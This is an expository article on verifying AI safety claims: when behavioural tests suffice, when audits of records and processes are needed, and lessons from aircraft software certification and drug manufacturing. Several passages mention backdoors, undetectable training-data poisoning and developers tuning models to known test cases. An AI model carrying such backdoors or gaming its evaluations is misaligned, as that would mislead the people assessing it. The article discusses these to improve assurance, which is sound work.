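# Which AI safety properties to check by testing behaviour and which by auditing the process

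## What a test can show and what an audit can show

Customers, regulators and insurers have to rely on what companies say about the AI systems they build. Some of these statements concern what the system does, and anyone who can run it can check them. Others concern how the company built the system, where its data came from, or what staff do before they change it. Running the system gives at most indirect evidence about these, so an assessor has to examine the company instead.

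A chatbot's maker might claim that the chatbot refuses at least 99% of requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, that the maker held licences for all the text it used in training, and that staff review every update before release.

An assessor can nearly settle the claim about refusals by sending the chatbot the request in many wordings and counting how often it refuses. Checking the licensing claim requires matching contracts and payment records against a copy of the training data. Asking the chatbot does not help, because its answer about its own training is just another output and may be wrong. For the claim about updates, the useful evidence is a list of releases, the approvals for each, and conversations with the people who gave those approvals.

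### Tests, audits and access

A behavioural test means running the system on chosen inputs and judging it by its outputs or actions. A process audit means examining records, staff and working practice to establish how a company made, decided or changed something. The literature uses "audit" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as an examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which includes tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses the word even for an assessment that consists only of queries to a model. The narrower usage is useful because it separates two kinds of evidence that go wrong in different ways.

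Despite its name, a test of a control belongs with auditing, because the assessor is examining the company's conduct and not the chatbot's. A control is a safeguard in the maker's process, such as a rule that no update ships without a second engineer's approval, and testing it means checking that the safeguard operated. The assessor picks a sample of past releases and looks, for each one, for the request, the reviewer's comments and a timestamp that puts the approval before the release. Brundage and colleagues list the kinds of evidence involved: approval emails, request tickets, decision logs, staff interviews, and walkthroughs in which the auditor traces a workflow from start to finish. The interviews and walkthroughs matter because a written procedure is evidence only of what somebody intended.

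How much an assessor can find out also depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels.

| Access level | What the assessor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the assessor's choice | Test sets, manual attempts to provoke a failure |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
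| White-box | The weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (intermediate values during a run), and the ability to train the model further | Stronger automated attacks, study of internal mechanisms, a search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, the company's own test results, details of deployment | Examination of methods and data, better-aimed tests |

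Outside-the-box access is independent of access to the model itself. An assessor can have all of a model's weights without knowing who approved its release, or have the complete approval file without being able to run the model.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous assessment. Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum, because only the trained model yields evidence about the particular system people will use. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Cen and Alur accept that queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions or whether they follow good practice. They give an example of a problem that examining the process might have caught. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did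 not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor reading the ranking objective could have asked why reactions were weighted so heavily.

### Kinds of claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, proposes asking of any claim what exactly is being claimed, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. Mismatches are easy to miss when claims of different kinds sound alike.

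The most modest kind of claim is about a single output, such as that the chatbot refused a given prompt on a given date. One run is enough to establish this but very little else, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random and the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated fixed prompts with fixed settings on Gemma-3N-E4B-it, a small open model. About 5.5% of responses were failures even with the randomness setting at zero, and the share rose as the setting went up. A customer usually wants to know the failure rate, meaning how often the system goes wrong over some range of use.

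An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks something, such as a hidden objective, a dangerous ability, or a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). A single example refutes such a claim, but no number of clean runs confirms it, because nobody can try every input. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about a black-box system. White-box access helps somewhat. An assessor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics can look for pandering in its conversations. With access to the activations, the assessor can also train a small classifier to tell from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot, Casper and colleagues regard that as stronger evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way than finding no pandering in the outputs, though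 the classifier may just be a poor one. Auditing the process can also supply evidence about absence. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that an attack through the training data can be imperceptible in the final model, so it is necessary to examine the inputs and how people handled them.

History claims are about what happened earlier, such as which data the company used, what it paid for, and who signed off. They include claims about provenance, which is the origin and handling history of data or of a model.

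There is no direct evidence yet for a claim about future conduct, such as a promise that staff will keep reviewing every update, so an assessor can only forecast whether the company will keep that promise. The assessor can establish that past reviews took place and that something makes the next one hard to skip, such as release software that blocks any update without a second signature.

### Same weights, different histories

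Testing outputs cannot always settle claims about a model's history, as it can claims about refusals, however well the prompts are chosen. A model's outputs depend on its weights, the input and, where the software picks words at random, the random draws. Its history affects the outputs only through the weights. Two models with identical weights but different histories therefore behave identically when run in the same way, and no test of outputs alone can tell them apart.

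Suppose two companies train models on the same million books, in the same order, with the same code and starting weights, but one company bought licences and the other copied the books from a pirate site. The two models end up with the same weights, apart from small numerical noise from the hardware. The claim that the books were licensed is true of only one model, but an assessor could not tell which by testing the models' behaviour or inspecting their weights, because a licence is an agreement between people and leaves no mark on the text.

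Identical weights can even come from different data. Training proceeds in steps. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of $b$ examples, computes for each a gradient $g_i$ (from which it works out how to adjust the weights so as to reduce the error on that example), and moves the weights by the average:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $\eta$ for the size of the step. The update depends on the batch only through the average, so a different batch with the same average produces the same weights. Replacing every batch that contains a certain book with one that has the same average but doesn't contain the book gives a second possible history for the same model, in which the company never used the book.

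In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model on request. They observed that two datasets with no example in common can yield arbitrarily similar weights, which at finite precision means the same weights. In experiments on standard models, they found substitute batches that matched the originals to within a small error. They concluded that nobody can verify unlearning from the finished weights, and that one has to inspect the method the company used.

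The argument rules out proof from outputs alone, but outputs can still be useful evidence. A chatbot that recites two pages of a novel word for word almost certainly had the novel, or long quotations from it, in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) accepts such extracted text as convincing evidence of use, along with watermarks that owners plant in their data before publishing it. It rejects membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour on a given text whether that text was in the training set. Measuring how often such guesses are false positives would require copies of the same model trained without the text, which nobody outside the company can make. Even convincing evidence that the company used the novel doesn't show whether it had permission, which has to be checked in its contracts.

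### What a clean run of trials shows

For failure rates, testing is the natural method, and simple arithmetic governs how far it reaches. Suppose the chatbot fails on each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who has just seen $n$ clean trials can ask how large $p$ could be before such a run becomes implausible, and the usual threshold for implausible is one chance in twenty:

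$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, as a reminder that these could still occur. They give the rule for samples above 30.

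For the chatbot, 300 refusals in 300 trials put the bound at 1%, just enough to support the claim that it refuses at least 99% of the time. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, too high to support the claim. With 30,000 trials and no failures, the bound falls to 0.01%, or one in 10,000. If people send the request a million times a year, the chatbot could give them the instructions up to 10,000 times under the 1% bound and up to 100 times under the 0.01% bound. The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate at or above the bound would produce so few failures in at most one test in twenty.

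Public safety benchmarks are small by this measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the calculation to eight of them, including StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 73% chance of completing StrongREJECT without a harmful answer. Bringing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest of the eight benchmarks has 2,100. For a harm rate of one in a hundred, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight have at least that many. Those seven can therefore support a claim like the chatbot maker's 99%, but none of the eight can support 99.9%.

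AI tests often fail to meet the formal conditions for this formula, which O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business* gives as independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Thirty wordings of the nerve-agent request, each sent ten times, are not 300 independent trials if failures cluster in certain wordings. In the worst case they are equivalent to about thirty trials, and the bound is 10%. Published results can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that developers had reported. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, Anthropic's from a set of tasks with thirty attempts at each, and Google's from challenges with between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as $n$ in the formula.

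The trials also have to resemble real use. A rate measured on prompts an assessor wrote holds for similar prompts, but someone who really wants the recipe will keep rewording the request until something works. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know what the tests contain can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Finally, test results apply only while the system stays the same. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, distinguishes the model from the larger system around it, which includes the system prompt (instructions the company places before every conversation) and any databases the model can consult. A model with no skill at hacking may gain some if its system prompt contains the documentation for hacking software. The paper suggests that a change of system prompt alone could warrant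 a new assessment. If the maker changes the chatbot's prompt after 30,000 trials without a failure, those results apply only to the earlier system.

### Where audits fall short

The most obvious weakness of auditing the chatbot's maker is that someone may have falsified the records. A dishonest company could try to use Thudi and colleagues' substitute batches to remove a book it used from its training log, but Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that the forging methods known at the time left errors large enough for a verifier to detect. A company can backdate approvals or invent meeting minutes without any such technique. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by assurance level, a stated degree of confidence in the auditor's conclusion. Only at the highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, could an auditor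 rule out serious deception by the company.

Genuine records can also be incomplete. An auditor may check every contract in the licensing folder and never learn of a dataset that is missing from it. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the central difficulty of audits at high assurance levels. Sampling does not solve it, because the auditor draws the sample from a list that the company supplied.

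Staff do not always follow written procedures, so an auditor also needs to test whether a control is used. The rule of three applies to files as it does to prompts: if all 60 releases in a sample were approved beforehand, up to about one release in twenty could still have gone out without prior approval. If a company ships only forty updates a year, the auditor can check the files for all of them. But an approval in the log shows only that a reviewer clicked a button, not that they read the change. The auditor has to ask about that in an interview, and people in interviews have reasons to give the answer that suits their employer.

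Even a complete and honest file, from a company that follows its own rules, does not show how the chatbot will behave. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the model's design, settings and starting weights, and that those models can differ widely in accuracy, fairness and robustness. The same training procedure can also produce models that differ this widely. This is the converse of the argument that identical weights can have several possible histories. An auditor who reads the data and the procedure can spot an obvious flaw, but cannot work out from them how often the chatbot will hand over the recipe. Reviewing updates has the same limit, since a careful reviewer can approve a change that makes refusals less reliable, and only someone who runs the new version will find out.

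## Flight software: failures too rare to measure by testing

By the rule of three, a company has to test for longer to rule out rarer failures. For the software that controls an airliner, this would take hundreds of thousands of years, so aviation authorities approve such software largely by examining how its makers wrote and checked it.

US and European regulations require that a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, be "extremely improbable". Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts this at around one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour for each kind of failure. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one way to derive this number. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems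 with ten possible catastrophic failures apiece, each of these 100 failures has to stay near one per billion hours to keep the expected total over the fleet's life to about one.

That failure rate is less strict than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that, at that rate, a single system would still have roughly a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

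### How long a test would have to run

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $10^{-9}$ per hour, a tester needs $3/10^{-9}$ hours (three billion) without a failure. That takes about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), sets a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this target would run for ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

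Computers have since become much cheaper, and a hundred thousand emulators running in real time could complete three billion hours in under four years. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but point out that other doubts then become more important. The simulated flights have to resemble real ones, and another program has to judge, billions of times, whether the output was right. If that program and the flight software are built on the same mistaken idea of what the aircraft should do, the program will pass the resulting error every time.

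Developers normally repair the faults they find, but reaching the target this way would take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, finding the last fault that had to be removed before a program met the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing finds the frequent faults early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers would need another long run without failures to have much confidence that it hadn't.

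### What prior belief can add

Engineers do not usually come to a test knowing nothing. They may have built similar systems before, and they may trust their methods. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines prior belief with evidence, to work out how much this helps. In a simple version of their formula, the chance that software will run for a further $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours of testing without failure is

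$$P(T > t) = \frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}$$

where $T$ is the time to the next failure and $b$ expresses prior confidence as if it were extra hours of failure-free running. For someone with no prior view, $b$ is zero. A thousand clean hours then give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing. Someone who starts with $b$ at a million and tests for a thousand hours ends up almost exactly where they began. The test has contributed next to nothing, so the prior belief needs a justification of its own.

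A development method's good track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the method has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the earlier products met the billion-hour target, which nobody can know until they have been in service for a very long time. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. They know of no convincing way to measure such similarity.

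Mathematical proof does not fully solve the problem either, because a proof can show that a program matches its formal specification even when that specification describes the wrong behaviour.

### Why redundant versions help less than hoped

With hardware, engineers get high reliability from mediocre parts by using several at once. The same idea for software is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote, so that the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Suppose each version fails once in a million inputs. If the failures are independent, then by Butler and Finelli's calculation

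$$P(\text{system fails}) \approx 3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

per input, or about one in 100 million per hour at one input a second. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

Experiments do not support the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Separate teams can make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Redundancy still improves reliability, but someone has to measure by how much.

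Joint failures are also too rare to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate the failure rate at about three in ten billion per hour, when it was one in ten million.

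Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: relax the requirement to a level that tests can confirm, or give up demonstrating it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power as an example of the first. Guidelines there told designers to assume that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, a rate that testing can support, and to use separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the required reliability.

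### How DO-178C responds

Civil aviation kept the requirement but does not make developers demonstrate that their software meets it. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sets no failure rate for developers to prove. RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed DO-178C in 2011 as an update of the 1992 standard DO-178B. Developers may propose another way to comply, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects those who choose DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level, as set out in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

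The level, from A to E, depends on the worst thing that could happen if the software misbehaved. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft decides it. Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools, gives the number of objectives at each level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
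| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that "with independence" means someone other than the author of an item has to verify it. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but a level A developer has to meet twelve more objectives with independence than a level B developer does.

In requirements tracing, developers record which item at each stage of the work came from which item at the stage before. They turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level software requirements. From level C upwards, they break these down into low-level requirements and write source code from them. A reviewer can pick a requirement and find its code and tests, or pick a piece of code and ask why it is there. Some requirements emerge only during design. Developers must send these "derived" requirements back to the safety assessors,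 who would otherwise not know about them.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. For example, a rule might allow reverse thrust to deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and one test with both conditions true is enough. At level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false, which takes a second test. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the wheels on the ground, and only the lever pulled. Rushby points out that coverage also helps find other problems. Developers have to derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so any code the tests never reach suggests either a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

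*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs the argument implicit in the standard, including the evidence behind each objective. In outline, the evidence divides as follows.

| What the developer has to show | From level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements match the system requirements and are accurate and consistent | D | Review of documents |
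| The program meets its high-level requirements, including with abnormal inputs | D | Tests |
| The program works with the computer it will fly on | D | Tests on that computer |
| Staff control versions and report problems | D | Records |
| Low-level requirements and source code match the stage above | C | Review of documents and code |
| The program meets its low-level requirements, including with abnormal inputs | C | Tests |
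| The tests covered the code | C, stricter at B and A | Analysis of test results |

Only five objectives are checked directly by running the finished program. There are two for each set of requirements and one for compatibility with the computer. Engineers run these tests to find where the program departs from its requirements, and nobody converts the number of passes into a failure rate.

The authority starts its reviews before the software is finished. FAA's *Order 8110.49 Chg 1* describes four reviews, covering planning, development, verification and final certification. According to Rapita Systems' *SOI #3*, the verification review takes place once the developer has examples of each kind of verification record. The final review checks that the developer has resolved all earlier findings. FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed some of the instructions for these reviews to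 give staff more flexibility.

### Whether careful work implies rare failures

The tolerable rate is one in ten million hours for a hazardous failure and one in 100,000 hours for a major failure. Yet at the higher levels, developers have to supply more evidence that the software is correct. Rushby calls this a conundrum because it is unclear how more evidence of correctness establishes a lower failure rate.

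Littlewood and Strigini made the objection more harshly in 1993. They interpreted the draft of DO-178B to mean that software must have a very low failure probability, that nobody can prove it does, and that authorities will therefore certify it by another, insufficient method. The standard's explanation, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that it offers no guidance on predicting reliability because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This is a fair reason to leave out a failure probability, but it does not show that meeting the standard's objectives makes failures rare enough.

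Defenders of the standard can point out that when Rushby wrote in 2011, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Rushby doubts that the standard deserves all the credit, because the companies were also experienced, the industry had a strong safety culture and aircraft designs changed slowly. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard mostly does not give the reasons for its objectives. The committee that wrote it largely agreed that the objectives were necessary, but not on why.

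Rushby's way of connecting process to failure rates uses an idea from Littlewood, Strigini and others. Careful development may leave software with no dangerous faults at all, in which case it will never fail dangerously however long it flies. Nobody can be sure of this for a given program, but one can assign it a probability. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

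Process evidence bears on the first factor and testing on the second. Rushby guesses, from incidents in which software played a part, that recent software may fail about once in ten million hours or more often, which is at least a hundred times the target rate for catastrophic failures. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, the level A process reduces the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. These numbers are rough, and the incidents did not cause crashes, but the numbers suggest that the process contributes a good deal and still falls well short of one in a billion on its own.

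In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini endorsed this view, that process evidence supports a claim that software is free of faults rather than a claim that it has any particular failure rate. By then, some people were citing their work to defend DO-178B, arguing that the standard was right to leave out a failure rate that nobody could demonstrate. Other engineers rejected probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another has to argue that it would lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. They also complained that after twenty years the industry had still collected little evidence of how well its practices worked.

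The incident reports suggest that the process is weakest at setting requirements. Essentially all the flight software failures that Rushby knew of came from faulty requirements, and none came from programming errors. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* describes a 2005 failure in which a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 made manoeuvres that its pilots had not commanded. The software had accepted data from a failed accelerometer, a situation that the tests had not covered. DO-178C offers limited protection against faulty requirements because it takes the system requirements and the safety assessment as given. Holloway and Graydon note that developers who follow it may correctly implement bad requirements.

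### Delegated review and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

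The software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had let it act on a single sensor, and had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail as MCAS would have, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and several warnings, so the crews faced a much more confusing situation than the test pilots had.

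According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response within about four seconds. Several Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf knew of the result but did not tell the agency.

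The FAA has long delegated reviews in this way. In 2011 Rushby described how it relied on reviewers employed by the companies whose work they checked. He acknowledged that this could look like a conflict of interest, but noted the counter-argument that insiders know the system better and that the FAA could never supply as many people. By the time of the MAX, Boeing itself managed the employees authorised to act for the FAA. The House report cites a 2016 survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

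The FAA was also working from outdated information. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and allowed it to move the tail much further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found in 2019 that Boeing had not updated the certification documents with these changes, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the extension to low speeds. As a result, the manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged.

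A few dozen simulator sessions with ordinary crews and a realistic sensor fault could have shown how pilots would react, whereas nobody can observe the failure rate of one in a billion hours that Butler and Finelli discussed. Boeing had a warning from one such session. The process failed because nobody properly tested the assumption behind the safety grade, and because the unfavourable result did not reach the FAA. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the agency and gave it the power to approve the staff whom companies choose for delegated work. Brundage and colleagues want comparable protection for AI audits, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer.

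### Standards for machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C is a poor fit for neural networks. Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "recognise the runway" to particular weights, because training adjusts all of them together. They also learn little from structural coverage. A typical network performs the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test image can execute every statement in the program.

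EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out "learning assurance" for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, and show that their data represent those conditions and are correctly labelled. They keep separate data for the final tests and document how they trained the model. They verify the model after training and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. Learning assurance still includes tests, but it shifts to the data much of the scrutiny that DO-178C applies to requirements and code. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

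Since 2019, SAE International (a US-based standards body) and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft in late 2025. The first edition covers only models that finish training before they enter service.

Learning assurance does not make a one-in-a-billion failure rate easier to measure, but designers can make safety depend less on the network. For conventional software, Rushby suggests adding a simple monitor that checks the safety requirements during flight and raises an alarm if the main system violates them, so that other systems ignore the main system's output. Assessors may find it credible that a small monitor is free of faults, even when they could not believe this of the main system. The probability that the main system fails and the monitor misses it is at most the main system's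 failure probability multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

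## Medicines: why batches are judged by how they were made

Flight software is hard to test because its failures must be so rare. Drugs are hard to test even when failures are much more common, because many quality tests destroy the product. To check whether a vial of injectable medicine is sterile, a laboratory opens it, puts the contents into a broth in which microbes would grow, and waits about two weeks. No patient can use that vial afterwards, and the result is only indirect evidence about the other vials in the batch.

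### What a sample of twenty can find

Suppose that a fraction $P$ of the vials in a large batch contain microbes, and that a laboratory tests $N$ vials chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad vial is

$$F = 1 - (1 - P)^N$$

If 0.1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated, testing a sample of 20 detects the contamination about 2% of the time, rising to about 18% if 1% are contaminated. Prince's *USP Sterility Test* tabulates such probabilities to show how easily a contaminated batch passes. The last column below follows from the same formula.

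| Contaminated vials | Chance that a sample of 20 catches the batch | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 29,956 |

The laboratory can test slightly fewer vials when the sample is a large part of the batch. With ten bad vials among 10,000, it would need to destroy about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of finding one. These figures hold only if the test detects every bad vial it is used on. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) cites the European Pharmacopoeia's warning that a pass means only that no microbe was found in that sample under those conditions.

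According to USP, the official compendium of US drug standards, proving that a batch is completely sterile would mean destroying every item, so its sterility can only be stated as a probability. Manufacturers can calculate that probability for heat sterilisation. Suppose experiments show that each minute at the sterilising temperature kills 90% of the spores present. A vial that starts with 100 spores has on average $100 \times 10^{-t}$ left after $t$ minutes, so after eight minutes about one vial in a million still contains a live spore. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to open three million vials to show this by testing. Instead, it needs evidence for the starting number of spores and the killing rate, plus a temperature record from the coldest part of the steriliser.

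The vial manufacturer has a formula that connects careful work with a failure rate, and DO-178C has nothing like it. But the manufacturer has to rely on the formula well beyond the range in which anyone has counted surviving microbes.

### How process validation works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued guidance on process validation in 1987. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), which replaced that guidance, states that quality "cannot be adequately assured" just by inspecting or testing the product during production or at the end. Manufacturers therefore have to collect evidence, from development through routine production, that their process can consistently deliver a good product.

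The guidance is not binding, but process validation is a legal requirement. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. Two chemically identical tablets can therefore differ in legal status, much as two models with identical weights can differ in whether their developers licensed the training data.

During process design, the first of FDA's three stages of validation, engineers run small-scale experiments to learn how differences in ingredients, equipment and settings affect the product. They use the results to set limits, such as a minimum time and temperature in the steriliser, and write these into the production instructions. FDA considers such limits essential when a property is hard to detect by sampling, as with microbial contamination, or when manufacturers cannot fully characterise the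 product.

In the qualification stage, the manufacturer shows that the equipment works under realistic loads, including stops and restarts. The usual staff then make full-scale batches under normal conditions. They follow a written protocol that sets the tests and pass criteria in advance, and they take more samples than in routine production. They may not leave out an unfavourable result without a documented scientific reason. Except in special cases, such as a drug shortage, the manufacturer can start selling the drug only after this stage succeeds.

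Continued verification lasts as long as the company makes the drug. Staff check measurements for drift from batch to batch, since suppliers, machines and people all change. Anyone who wants to change the process has to give a written reason and get approval from the quality unit, the department that can stop a release. A large change may require new design and qualification work.

Inspectors check whether all this happened by comparing batch records with the production instructions and reading cleaning logs, raw laboratory data and investigations of failed results. Much depends on small record-keeping habits. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes a New Jersey laboratory where staff wrote results in black ink, checkers verified them in red, and nobody was allowed to use correction fluid.

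Samples of the finished product from each batch must still meet the specification, and US rules require a sterility test on every lot labelled sterile, although the test is weak. Testing works well for errors that affect a whole batch. If a worker weighs out half the intended amount of active ingredient, testing almost any handful of tablets will reveal the error, even if the paperwork is perfect. The sterility test will also usually catch a batch in which one vial in ten is contaminated.

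### Measuring during production

The main obstacle to testing is that it uses up the product, so better instruments can change which method suits a property. A sensor that shines near-infrared light on a tablet can estimate its dose without damaging it. In real-time release testing, the manufacturer approves a batch using measurements made during production, without waiting for laboratory tests on finished samples. The FDA began encouraging the underlying methods, called process analytical technology, in 2004, according to its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations*.

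For dose, this shifts the evidence back towards testing, because a manufacturer can measure thousands of tablets instead of twenty. Inspectors still need to check the measuring system and the control loop that adjusts production in response, which is where FDA advises companies using these methods to concentrate validation. If a sensor is miscalibrated, the system would pass bad tablets and also adjust the machinery to make more of them. Sterility still depends mainly on controlling the process, because a few spores in a sealed vial are much harder to detect than a dose that is a milligram short.

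### Ranbaxy's false records

Judging a product by its process works only if the records are true. Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian company, sold generic medicines in the United States partly on the basis of invented data. In May 2013 it pleaded guilty to seven criminal counts, including selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the government, and agreed to pay $500 million.

Much of the false data concerned stability. To justify an expiry date, a manufacturer keeps samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. In a letter to the company, FDA (2009) said that staff at the Paonta Sahib plant had instead put hundreds of samples in refrigerators before testing them, some for an estimated 201 days. Staff had also reported tests as months apart when they had run them on the same day or within a few days. Some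 batch records carried the signatures of employees who were not in the building on the date shown.

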